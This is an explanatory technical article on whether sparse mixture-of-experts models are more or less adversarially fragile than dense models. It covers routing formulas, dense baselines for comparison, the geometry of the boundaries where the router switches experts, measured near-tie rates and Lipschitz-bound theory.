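# Are Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models More or Less Adversarially Fragile than Dense Models?

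## What is a sparse mixture-of-experts model, and what would make it fragile?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network in which some layers contain several sub-networks, called experts. A small network called the router scores the experts and chooses which to use for each input, and the layer combines their outputs. The model is sparse if it runs only a few experts at a time. A dense model has no router and uses all of its weights on every input. Language-model developers adopted the sparse design because it lets them store far more weights without a proportional increase in computation, and several of the largest models with published weights in 2026 use it.

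Both sparse and dense neural networks can fail on deliberately altered inputs. A classifier that labels a photograph correctly may mislabel it after changes to the pixels too small for a person to notice. A model is adversarially fragile if it fails easily in this way and adversarially robust if it doesn't. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, were by their own account the first to examine this weakness in MoE models in both theory and experiment. They saw reasons sparse models might be more or less robust than dense ones, and thought that nobody could know the answer in advance.

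### One layer, step by step

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer updates a vector of numbers for every token. Within a layer, attention mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. Designers usually replace this feed-forward network with the experts, each of which is a small feed-forward network. Image models can work the same way, with patches of the image as tokens.

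Write x for the vector that enters the layer, E₁ to Eₙ for the experts and W for the router's weight matrix. The layer then computes four things in turn:

- the router scores, s = Wx;
- the set A of the k experts with the highest scores (top-k routing);
- the gate weights, gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ∈A exp(sⱼ) for each expert i in A, and zero for the rest;
- the output, y = Σᵢ∈A gᵢ Eᵢ(x).

A softmax computes the gate weights by turning any set of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) introduced the sparse layer in this form, adding random noise to the scores to help spread inputs across the experts.

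For example, suppose a layer has three experts and k = 2, and the router scores are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9. Experts 1 and 2 run, and expert 3 does not. The exponentials of the two chosen scores are 7.39 and 2.72, so the gate weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If, for one number in the output, expert 1 returns 1.0 and expert 2 returns 2.0, the layer returns 0.73 × 1.0 + 0.27 × 2.0 = 1.27. Expert 3 would have returned −4.0, but this has no effect while it isn't chosen. If a small change to the input raises expert 3's score from 0.9 to 1.1, it replaces expert 2 and the output becomes −0.45.

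Published models differ from this recipe in ways that can matter to an attacker. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) applies the softmax to all the experts before selecting any, and does not rescale the selected experts' weights. In the example, those weights would be 0.59 and 0.22, and the output would be 1.02. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), the router in Kimi K3, a large open model from 2026, adds a correction term to each expert's score when it selects the top 16, but computes the gate weights without that term. The router can therefore select one expert over another that would have had a larger gate weight. In such a model, the routing boundary, meaning the set of inputs at which a chosen and an unchosen expert have equal scores, has to be computed from the corrected scores.

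DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models in which a fixed hash function of the token's ID number determines the experts in the first three MoE layers. In those layers, a routing change (the replacement of one or more chosen experts) requires a different token, so a small shift in the token's vector cannot cause one.

### Load balancing and capacity

Routers have a tendency to collapse. Shazeer and colleagues found that theirs kept giving large weights to the same few experts, and that the imbalance fed itself: favoured experts trained faster, so the router picked them more. They added a penalty to the training objective, proportional to the squared coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the experts' total gate weights over a batch of examples. A simpler penalty has since become common. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024)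 writes it as

L = N Σᵢ Dᵢ Pᵢ

where N is the number of experts, Dᵢ the share of tokens that go to expert i and Pᵢ the average probability that the router assigns to it. With three experts, one per token and perfectly even use, the sum comes to 3 × 3 × (1/3 × 1/3) = 1. If every token goes to one expert with near certainty, it comes to 3.

The penalty conflicts with the model's main objective, and *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that it can reduce performance if developers weight it badly. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) instead adds a bias to each expert's score and adjusts it during training. Correction terms like Kimi K3's come from this method. *DeepSeek-V4* combines it with a very light penalty, and Kimi sets the allocation for K3 from the quantiles of the router scores.

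The choice of balancing method may affect robustness. *Robust Experts* (2025), a study of adversarial training for image models, distinguishes losses that even out expert use across a batch from a loss that pushes the router's scores for each input closer together. When the scores are closer, a smaller perturbation should be enough to reorder them.

Balancing on average still leaves some batches lopsided, so many implementations also set a hard ceiling. *GShard* (2020) enforced one for layers that send each token to at most two experts, and *Switch Transformers* (2021) gives the usual formula:

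expert capacity = (tokens per batch / number of experts) × capacity factor.

With 1,024 tokens, eight experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert accepts up to 160 tokens. Once an expert is full, the layer skips the computation for any further token sent to it, and the residual connection (the path that carries a layer's input around it) passes that token's vector on unchanged. *Routers in Vision Mixture of Experts* (Liu, Blondel and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure, which goes through the tokens in order and fills each expert until its buffer runs out. A token's result can therefore depend on which other tokens share its batch. If a server batches several users' requests together and enforces a capacity limit, another user's text could in principle change what the model computes for yours.

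### Why designers accept the complication

Adding experts while keeping k fixed lets a model store more with hardly any extra arithmetic per token, because only the router's computation grows. Shazeer and colleagues trained a series of language models that all used about eight million multiply-and-add operations per word. A model with four experts, all always running, performed about as well as ordinary networks with the same computation. One with 4,096 experts, four of them running at a time, reached a perplexity 24% lower (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word). Excluding embeddings, a small model in *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) with 4.6 million active parameters, meaning weights used for one input, can have anywhere from 4.6 million to 222 million parameters in total.

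Sparse mixture-of-experts models need a lot of memory because, as *Tying the Loop* (2026) points out, all the experts must stay loaded even though each token uses few of them.

The open-weight models of 2026 have greatly increased the ratio of stored to active weights. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports 2.8 trillion parameters, with 16 of 896 experts running per token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs 6 of 384, plus one shared expert that processes every token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives total and active sizes but doesn't describe the architecture, which gen-ai.news' *Welcome Muse Spark Open* (2026) identifies as a mixture of experts. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* reports that the active size of DeepSeek's later V4.1-Flash depends on whether the token belongs to the prompt or to the answer.

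| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters per token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, plus 196 billion of lookup memory | 8 billion (prompt), 16 billion (answer) | 69 or 35, without the memory |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 42 billion | 19 |

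### What counts as an attack

Let f be a classifier, x an input and y its correct label. An adversarial example is an altered input x + δ that the model gets wrong although the alteration δ stays within a stated limit ε:

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ₂ norm is the straight-line distance, √(Σ δᵢ²), which allows a large change to a few pixels if the rest hardly change. A result under one norm does not carry over to the other, and a robustness figure is hard to interpret without its ε. Text has no equally natural norm, so attacks on language models usually limit which tokens an attacker may add or replace.

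The attacker looks for the δ that makes the model's loss ℓ (its training measure of error) as large as possible:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ), y).

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so attacks search. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, takes a small step in the direction that increases it, moves the result back inside the limit if it has strayed outside, and repeats. For the ℓ∞ norm, one step is

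xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(xₜ), y))],

where α is the step size and Π the move back inside the limit.

How much we can learn from a PGD result depends on the attack's settings. Puigcerver and colleagues set the step size α to ε divided by the number of steps. A pixel that starts at its clean value can then reach the edge of the permitted range only if every step moves it in the same direction, which makes the attack rather weak. With larger steps, the attack can correct an earlier move and still use the whole range.

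Gradient-based attacks such as PGD are a less reliable test of sparse models. The gradient describes how the output changes while the chosen experts stay the same, so it carries no information about the jump that occurs when the router selects a different expert. With k = 1 and a softmax over the chosen expert alone, the gate weight is always exactly 1, and no gradient reaches the router. PGD may still cross a routing boundary, but only by accident. An MoE model that withstands PGD could therefore be robust, or the attack could have searched in poor directions.

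This is a reason to want more than one attack. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, runs a set of different attacks that need no hand-tuned settings, among them versions of PGD that adapt their own step size and a random search that uses no gradients. An input counts as safe only if it survives all of them:

(1/M) Σᵢ minₐ 1[f(xᵢ + δᵢₐ) = yᵢ],

where M is the number of test inputs, δᵢₐ is the perturbation that attack a finds for input i, and the bracket equals 1 if the label is still right and 0 if it is wrong. With only one attack in the set, the same expression gives the robust accuracy under that attack, meaning the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Such figures are upper limits, because a better attack can only lower them.

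Adversarial training is the usual defence. At every training step the developer attacks the current model and trains it on the altered inputs. With θ for the model's weights, the goal becomes

minimise over θ the average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y).

The last piece of vocabulary belongs to theory. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input:

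L = max over x ≠ x′ of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖.

If every class score has a Lipschitz constant of at most L and the correct class leads by a margin m, no perturbation smaller than m/(2L) can change the label. For a given margin, a smaller L therefore guarantees robustness to larger perturbations. A function that jumps has no finite L, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

### Which dense model should it beat?

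The claim that a sparse model is more robust than a dense model is incomplete unless it specifies which dense model. There are four reasonable baselines, and they can differ in size by a factor of ten or more.

**Equal compute per input.** The dense baseline does as much arithmetic per input as the MoE model. Puigcerver and colleagues used this match, which suits a developer with a fixed budget for serving each request. The match depends on which operations are counted. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026), for instance, counts the multiplications in the attention, the feed-forward networks, the router and the output layer, but leaves out normalisation, the softmax and the top-k selection. Models matched this way may still differ in running time. The MoE model also stores many more weights. At its largest scale, *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compares a dense model of one billion parameters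 with an MoE model of 8.5 billion.

In a comparison at **equal total parameters**, the dense baseline stores as many weights as the MoE model and uses all of them for every token. This comparison suits a team limited by memory, and it is a much harder test for the MoE model. The baseline is also expensive to build, since a dense model the size of Kimi K3 would use 27 times as many weights per token as K3 does.

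**Equal clean accuracy.** Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs. An MoE model can classify more attacked inputs correctly just because it is more accurate overall, and a baseline with the same clean accuracy rules out that explanation.

A dense baseline **the size of a single expert path** keeps the shared parts of the network and replaces each MoE layer with one expert. Comparing the MoE model with this baseline measures what the other experts and the router add. The baseline is nearly the same model as the equal-compute baseline when k = 1, but it is smaller, and so easier to beat, when k is 2 or more.

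An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of dense baseline. Suppose an image model has 40 million shared weights and eight experts of 30 million each, and runs two experts per image. It stores 280 million weights and uses 100 million of them for each image. A laboratory trains four dense baselines on the same images and runs the same attack on all five models at the same ε.

| Model (all figures invented) | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | MoE model's lead |
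|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoE model | 280 million, 100 million active | 80% | 42% | |
| Dense, single expert path | 70 million | 75% | 35% | +7 points |
| Dense, equal compute | 100 million | 77% | 38% | +4 points |
| Dense, equal clean accuracy | 160 million | 80% | 44% | −2 points |
| Dense, equal total parameters | 280 million | 83% | 48% | −6 points |

The same MoE model is more robust than the dense model in the equal-compute row and less robust in the equal-total row, so a paper that reported only one row could truthfully conclude that experts improve robustness or that they reduce it, depending on the row. The equal-accuracy row suggests that the MoE model leads at equal compute because it is a better classifier in general, and that routing makes it slightly less robust when accuracy is the same.

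A fair comparison also requires the two models to share training data and training method, but large MoE language models almost never have a dense counterpart that matches them this closely. The base-model comparison in *DeepSeek-V4*, for example, covers three MoE models and no dense one. When someone attacks a public MoE model and a public dense model from different developers, the results reflect differences in the developers' safety training as well as in architecture.

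### Two opposed expectations

A sparse model may be more fragile than a dense one because an attacker can also target its router. A dense model computes one fixed function, so the attacker can only look for inputs on which that function does badly. With a sparse model, the attacker can also push the router scores until another expert takes over, and Puigcerver and colleagues note that the two experts may compute very different things. Shazeer and colleagues, who invented the sparse layer, acknowledged its "theoretically scary discontinuities" but added that these had caused no trouble in practice. That is weak evidence of robustness to attack, because they worked on language modelling and translation of ordinary text, where nobody was searching for bad inputs.

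MoE models may also be fragile because each expert trains on little data. In a batch of b examples, an expert receives kb/n of them on average, where n is the number of experts. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* reports that MoE models overfit more than dense ones when trained repeatedly on the same data. A routing change sends an expert inputs that usually go to other experts, and it may have had almost no training on inputs like these.

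The opposite expectation, that MoE models are more robust, rests on their size. Larger networks have generally been more robust in experiments, and a theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke gives a possible reason. As Puigcerver and colleagues summarise it, a function with P parameters that memorises N data points in D dimensions has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(ND/P). Quadrupling the parameters therefore halves this lower bound. The bound does not depend on computation, so an MoE model might benefit from all its stored weights while running only some of them. But the bound only limits how smooth the function can be. Training may produce a much less smooth function, and a separate argument is needed to show whether experts actually lower the constant.

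Specialisation could also help. If the data fall into distinct groups, each expert has a simpler task than a dense network that must handle every group, and it can ignore features that matter only to other groups. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) tested this on artificial data with a perfectly modular structure and found that random noise hurt MoE models less than dense ones. However, the experiment gave the MoE models the correct routing, which ruled out the routing errors an attacker would try to cause. Random noise is also much less harmful than the worst perturbation an attacker could find.

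Both expectations can hold for the same network because they concern different parts of the input space. Between routing boundaries, a sparse model behaves like an ordinary network, and its fragility depends on how steeply its output changes. At a boundary, its fragility depends on how much the outputs of the outgoing and incoming experts differ. A sparse model whose output changes less steeply between boundaries than that of its dense baseline would still be more fragile if most inputs were within ε of a boundary and the experts on either side assigned different labels.

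## How close do inputs lie to a point where the router switches experts?

An attacker can exploit a routing boundary only if it is close enough to the input to reach and crossing it changes the output enough. For a single layer, both the distance and the size of the change can be calculated from the layer's formula. It is harder to determine how often real inputs lie close to a boundary, and researchers have mostly measured this indirectly.

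### Cells and the distance to their walls

Consider one layer with n experts and top-k routing. For any set A of k experts, the inputs for which the router chooses exactly those experts form the region

C_A = {x : sᵢ(x) > sⱼ(x) for every i in A and every j outside A}.

Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call such a region a cell in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*. Each inequality compares two linear scores, so it divides the space in two along a flat boundary, and the cell is the region where all k(n − k) inequalities hold. The same experts run everywhere inside the cell, so the layer is continuous there.

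With three experts and k = 2, there are three cells, one for each expert that can score lowest, and each cell has two walls. *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth* (2026) describes these cells as convex cones and notes that the softmax does not move their walls because it preserves the order of the scores. Larger models have far more complicated cells. Kimi K3 chooses 16 of 896 experts, so each cell is defined by 16 × 880 = 14,080 inequalities, although many of them are probably redundant.

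To find the distance to a wall, let i be a chosen expert and j an unchosen one, and write wᵢ and wⱼ for their router vectors, which are rows of the matrix W. The gap between their scores is

sᵢ − sⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · x.

If the attacker adds δ to x, the gap changes by (wᵢ − wⱼ) · δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is at most ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ ‖δ‖, and it reaches that size only if δ points directly along wᵢ − wⱼ or directly against it. Closing the gap therefore takes a perturbation of length at least

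r = (sᵢ − sⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖.

A score gap of 0.1 and a norm of 2 give a distance of 0.05. The nearest switching boundary is the one with the smallest distance r among all pairs of a chosen and an unchosen expert. This may not be the pair with the smallest gap, because a gap of 0.15 with a norm of 5 gives a distance of only 0.03.

This formula measures distance in the ℓ₂ norm. Under an ℓ∞ limit, which lets the attacker change every coordinate a little, the formula uses the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of wᵢ − wⱼ instead of the vector's length. If wᵢ − wⱼ has 1,000 coordinates of equal size and a length of 2, that sum is about 63, and changing each input coordinate by 0.0016 closes the same gap of 0.1.

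The formula also measures distance at the layer's input, whereas an attacker of an image model changes pixels. If the earlier layers can stretch a change by a factor of at most ten, a boundary at a distance of 0.05 from the layer's input is at least 0.005 away in pixel space. It could be much further away, because changing the pixels may barely move the layer's input in the direction the attacker needs. The formula is also only an approximation for some routers, because their boundaries are curved, for example if they pass the scores through a sigmoid and then add a correction term for load balancing.

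### How far the output jumps

Suppose the input reaches a wall where the chosen expert i and the unchosen expert j have equal scores. Replacing i with j leaves the sum in the softmax unchanged, because the two exponentials are equal. The other experts keep their gate weights and j takes over the weight g that i had. The output therefore jumps by

g · (Eⱼ(x) − Eᵢ(x)).

When three experts have scores 2, 1 and 1 and k = 2, the expert at the cutoff has a gate weight of 0.27, as in the previous section's example. If the outputs of the two tied experts differ by 2, switching between them makes the layer's output jump by 0.54. With k = 1, the gate weight is 1 and the jump is 2. With k = 8 and equal weights, the jump is 0.25. Running more experts therefore makes each jump smaller, provided the experts' outputs differ by the same amount.

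These numbers depend on the router's design. If the layer applies the softmax to all three experts before selecting two, and doesn't rescale the selected weights, the weight in the example falls to 0.21 and the jump to 0.42. A router like Kimi K3's, which selects experts by corrected scores but weights them by uncorrected ones, can give the incoming expert a different weight from the outgoing one. The layer's output can then jump even if the two experts produce the same output.

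Tran Huu and colleagues looked for such jumps in a four-layer MoE model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each layer had 32 experts, with k = 4. For each layer, they generated thousands of random input vectors, picked a boundary with a large jump in one output coordinate, and moved the input across it at a right angle. As they made the step smaller, the difference between the outputs on the two sides did not shrink to zero. A copy of the model with the same weights but a smoothed router had no jump.

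This confirms that training does not make neighbouring experts agree at every boundary. We can't infer the size of a typical jump from this result, because the researchers selected boundaries for their large jumps and started from random vectors, not photographs. They also measured a layer's output, not the predicted class, which may well stay the same when one coordinate of that output jumps.

### Pairwise ties and random paths

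More than two experts can tie at the cutoff. Tran Huu and colleagues define the order of a discontinuity as the number of tied experts minus one, so a tie between one chosen and one unchosen expert has order 1. In three dimensions, ties of order 1 form walls, those of order 2 form the edges where walls meet, and those of order 3 form corners.

Although these sets have no volume, the space around them does. The researchers calculate what fraction of a ball of radius R around the origin lies within ε of a tie. A tie of order m imposes m independent equations, so a point near it has to be within ε in m directions at once. The fraction of the ball near such a tie therefore shrinks in proportion to (ε/R)ᵐ.

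For example, a vector in 1,000 dimensions whose coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 typically has a length of about 31.6. If R is set to 31.6, the theorem's leading term implies that about 4% of the ball lies within ε = 0.05 of any given plane where two experts tie, and about 0.12% lies that close to a given three-way tie. But 32 experts form ten times as many triples as pairs, which offsets much of the difference. Pairwise ties dominate overwhelmingly only when ε is even smaller, and the theorem is about small ε/R.

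A second theorem covers an input perturbed by Brownian motion, the limit of a random walk with ever smaller steps. By this theorem, the path leaves its cell in finite time, and with probability one it leaves through a pairwise tie. A tie of order 2 or more would require at least two independent gaps to reach zero at the same moment. Together, these gaps trace a Brownian path in two or more dimensions, which almost surely never hits a point fixed in advance.

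They also bound how soon this happens. If the noise has unit strength in every direction, the probability that the path has hit a boundary by time t is at least

2(1 − Φ(r/√t)),

where r is the distance to the nearest wall and Φ(z) the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The proof follows only the distance to that one wall, which performs a one-dimensional Brownian motion. The chance that such a path has touched zero by time t is twice the chance that it is below zero at time t. Other walls can only raise the total, so the result is a lower bound.

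At time t, the noise has a standard deviation of √t in each coordinate. With r = 0.05, the bound is 5% at a standard deviation of 0.025, 32% at 0.05 and 62% at 0.1.

### Why an attacker needs so much less

These theorems do not carry over to attacks, because they assume a random process and an attacker has little reason to change inputs at random. Tran Huu and colleagues introduce the process with the example of "an adversarial actor making small stochastic updates", but they acknowledge in their conclusion that adversarial perturbations may deviate from random diffusion, and they leave such perturbations to future work.

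In high dimensions, random noise typically has to be far longer than a targeted perturbation to make the router switch experts. If an input in 1,000 dimensions lies 0.05 from the nearest routing boundary, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per coordinate crosses that boundary in only about a third of cases, even though the noise has a length of about 0.05 × √1000 = 1.6. An attacker who knows the router's weights can cross it every time with a perturbation barely longer than 0.05.

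If the random noise can be no longer than the attacker's perturbation, its standard deviation is 0.0016 per coordinate. The boundary where the router switches experts is then about 32 standard deviations away, so the noise will practically never reach it. A router that keeps choosing the same experts under random noise may therefore be easy for an attacker to switch. The attacker's advantage over random noise grows with the square root of the number of dimensions.

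The distance r is the smallest change to the layer's input that an attacker needs to switch experts. Barring coincidence, the shortest path out of a cell crosses a boundary where only two experts tie, so the first crossing normally replaces one expert. A larger perturbation can cross more boundaries. An attacker can also skip the nearest boundary and aim for another within ε where the experts disagree more.

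An attacker with access to the weights can easily find the direction. Although the gradient of the loss contains no information about the jump, the gap between two scores is differentiable within a cell, so the attacker can compute the gap's gradient with respect to the pixels and use it to shrink the gap directly.

### How close real inputs are

The volume calculation treats every point in a ball as equally likely, but real inputs such as photographs and sentences occupy a small, uneven part of the input space. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Rastegar, 2026) instead uses "boundary mass", the probability that a real input has a score gap below some width. Its theory covers top-1 routing, where the gap is between the highest and second-highest scores. If the scores are smooth and change as the input crosses the boundary, and if inputs are not concentrated there,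 boundary mass grows at most in proportion to the width when the width is small. Halving ε should then roughly halve the share of inputs within reach of the boundary, but the constant of proportionality depends on the data and has to be measured.

Xin (2026) made the most direct measurement in *MoE Pretraining*, training small language models with about 25 million parameters and increasing the number of experts while keeping total and active parameters fixed. For each token, Xin divided the score gap between the last chosen and the first unchosen expert by the spread of that token's scores, and called the decision a near-tie if the result was below 0.01.

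| Experts | Experts run per token | Near-ties, share of routing decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2.7% |
| 16 | 4 | 6.6% |
| 32 | 8 | 11.9% |
| 64 | 16 | 23.3% |

Near-ties become roughly twice as common each time the number of experts doubles, because more scores fall within the same range. If this pattern held for current open models, which have hundreds of experts, most of their routing decisions would be near-ties.

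These shares may not extrapolate that far, because Xin measured them within the first 32 of 1,221 training steps, when the routers had learned very little. A router trained for longer might separate the experts more clearly. The experiment also increased the number of experts run per token along with the total, so it does not isolate the effect of either. Model size seems to matter less. With 16 experts, the share rose only from 6.6% to 7.8% as the models grew from 25 million to 117 million parameters.

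*How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro, 2026) provides some indirect evidence about routers at the end of training. Its one-billion-parameter language model was trained on ten billion tokens and had 27 experts in each MoE layer, two of which ran per token. In the version with an ordinary softmax, the 25 experts that did not run held 66% of the router's probability between them, so the router's preference for the two it chose was far from decisive.

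Brogueira and colleagues report the gap between the first and second scores, but both of those experts run anyway, so the gap that matters is between the second and third. Their figure for the spread of the scores, 0.86, allows a rough estimate of it. If the 27 scores came from a normal distribution with that spread, the second and third would be about 0.2 apart on average, and the gap of 0.1 in the worked example would be quite ordinary.

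A model with more boundaries is not necessarily more erratic, because its output may jump less at each one. Xin retrained each model after changing only the order in which the computers added numbers, then compared the two copies. By the end of training, the copies disagreed on 68% of routing decisions with 8 experts and on essentially all of them with 64. Their predictions differed by about the same amount in both cases, 0.80 and 0.81 times the difference caused by a new random seed.

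Xin suggests that many small experts are largely interchangeable. A second reason follows from the jump formula, because a model that runs 16 experts gives each less weight than one that runs two. However, the comparison is between two separately trained models, and perturbing the input to a single model might have a different effect.

### Several layers

Real models have many MoE layers, and each adds its own boundaries. In input space, the first MoE layer's boundaries are curved because the computation before it is nonlinear. The second layer's boundaries are also broken, because its router's scores jump where the first layer's output jumps. The model can therefore switch experts in the second layer without passing through an input where the two experts' scores are equal, and the distance formula doesn't cover such a switch.

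Whether a jump in one layer causes a switch in the next depends on its direction. A jump of length 0.54 is more than ten times the 0.05 distance to the switching boundary in the worked example. But if it points in a random direction in 1,000 dimensions, it covers only about 0.54/√1000 = 0.017 of distance towards any particular boundary. That is too short to reach one 0.05 away, though the jump might cross a closer one. An attacker can do better by choosing a first switch whose jump points towards a boundary in the next layer.

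Even without such chains, an attacker has many more decisions to target. An image model that cuts each picture into 196 patches and has six MoE layers makes 1,176 routing decisions per picture. If the attacker had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being able to change each decision, 69% of pictures would contain at least one decision the attacker could change. However, switching one expert for one patch may achieve very little.

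Developers have seen this compounding disrupt the training of language models. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates the text and another computes the updates. Both use the same weights but round differently. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the experts chosen by two such programs for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open MoE model, on 2,048 mathematics problems and the model's answers. The programs disagreed on about 10% of routing decisions, and for 94% of tokens they disagreed in at least one layer.

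On average, the programs disagreed in about six layers per token. If the disagreements were independent, more than 99% of tokens would have had at least one, so they evidently cluster in some tokens. An early switch may set off later ones. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how such differences propagate and accumulate from layer to layer, and reports that large differences in the model's output scores were more common when the programs disagreed in more layers. Some tokens may also lie close to boundaries throughout the network.

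Rounding errors are tiny and not adversarial, so the 94% figure suggests that nearly every token in this model passes close to a routing boundary at some point. An attacker who can only replace whole tokens makes much larger changes and should easily change the routing.

Most switches caused by rounding do little harm, but a few matter. Ma and colleagues estimated the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between the two programs' token probabilities. It was 0.0015 for the MoE model and 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model. The share of tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two was about ten times as high in the MoE model. When the researchers forced the second program to use the experts that the first had chosen, the MoE model's divergence fell to 0.00075, so routing changes accounted for most of its excess over the dense model. Qwen3-8B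 is only a rough baseline, because it has more active parameters than the MoE model and far fewer in total, but the fall after fixing the experts compares the MoE model only with itself.

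## Does theory predict that experts help or hurt robustness?

The theorems published so far support both answers. Experts make a model less sensitive to its input if each handles a distinct kind of data, and more sensitive where the router is undecided between experts that disagree. Puigcerver and colleagues derived both effects, but they had to replace the hard choice of experts with a smooth one because a discontinuous function has no finite Lipschitz constant.

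### A bound with an expert term and a router term

The smooth model runs every expert on every input:

f(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ(x) fᵢ(x), with pᵢ(x) = exp(sᵢ · x) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ · x).

Here fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, taken to be a single number such as one class score. The vector sᵢ is that expert's row of the router matrix, pᵢ(x) is its gate weight, and E is the number of experts. The Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function is the greatest length its gradient reaches, so the task is to bound the gradient. By the product rule,

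∇f = Σᵢ pᵢ ∇fᵢ + Σᵢ fᵢ ∇pᵢ.

The sum with ∇fᵢ describes how the experts' outputs change while the gate weights stay fixed. If expert i has Lipschitz constant Lᵢ, the length of this sum is at most Σᵢ pᵢLᵢ, a weighted average that cannot exceed the largest Lᵢ. The sum with ∇pᵢ describes how the gate weights change. Differentiating the softmax gives ∇pᵢ = pᵢ(sᵢ − s̄), where s̄ = Σⱼ pⱼsⱼ is the average router vector. Together these give the bound:

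‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ Σᵢ pᵢLᵢ + ‖Σᵢ pᵢ fᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)‖.

The router term, on the right, depends only on how much the experts disagree. Adding the same number to every expert's output leaves this term unchanged, because the weighted deviations pᵢ(sᵢ − s̄) sum to zero.

With two experts, s₁ − s̄ equals p₂(s₁ − s₂) and s₂ − s̄ equals −p₁(s₁ − s₂). The vector inside the router term therefore simplifies to p₁p₂(f₁ − f₂)(s₁ − s₂). It almost vanishes when one expert holds nearly all the weight. For a given disagreement it is largest when each holds half:

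(1/4)(f₁ − f₂)(s₁ − s₂).

This is an upper bound, so a large value does not prove that a model is fragile. The expert and router parts of the gradient may point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

### Sharpening the router

To get from the smooth model to a sparse one, divide the router scores by a temperature τ and let τ fall towards zero. The expert with the highest score then takes all the weight, which is top-1 routing. Dividing the scores by τ has the same effect as making the router vectors 1/τ times longer, so at a tie the router term becomes

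(1/(4τ)) (f₁ − f₂)(s₁ − s₂).

It grows without limit unless the two experts give the same output at the tie. For example, two experts could have constant outputs that differ by 2 and router vectors whose difference has length 2.

| Temperature τ | Steepness at the tie | Distance over which an expert's weight rises from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.022 |

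As the slope gets steeper, it also gets shorter, and the total change from one side to the other stays at 2. In the limit, the slope becomes the jump described in the previous section. The damage an attacker can do by crossing the boundary therefore depends on the size of the jump, which an infinite Lipschitz constant does not measure.

On average, the smooth model is still a good approximation to the hard one. If the gap between two experts' scores follows a standard normal distribution, both experts have at least 10% of the weight for 17% of inputs at τ = 0.1, but for only 1.8% at τ = 0.01. Rastegar proves that, for bounded outputs and well-behaved boundaries, the average squared errors of the two models differ by at most a constant times τ for small τ. Closeness on average does not help against an attacker, who can move any input within ε of the boundary onto it, and the share of such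 inputs does not shrink as τ falls.

### Linear experts with fixed routing

The expert term favours MoE models if the experts have smaller Lipschitz constants than a dense model does. Puigcerver and colleagues studied when this happens for linear experts, with the assignment of inputs to experts fixed in advance. Each expert fits its own group of training inputs by least squares. The dense baseline is one linear model that fits all the groups and does the same amount of arithmetic per input as one expert. A linear model with weight vector w has Lipschitz constant ‖w‖. If several weight vectors fit equally well, the analysis uses the shortest.

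The experts do best when the groups are orthogonal, meaning that every input in one group is at right angles to every input in the others. The dense solution w* is then the sum of the experts' solutions w₁ to w_E, which are also at right angles, so by Pythagoras

‖w*‖² = ‖w₁‖² + … + ‖w_E‖².

If the vectors of all E experts have the same length, each expert's Lipschitz constant is 1/√E times that of the dense model. This factor is 0.5 for four experts and about 0.18 for 32.

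A small example shows where the gain comes from. Let the input (1, 0) have target 1 and the input (0, 1) have target −1. The dense solution is (1, −1), with length 1.41, and the experts' solutions are (1, 0) and (0, −1), each with length 1. The dense solution fits both points exactly, and each expert fits its own. But when the second coordinate of the input (1, 0) changes, the dense model's output changes and the first expert's does not.

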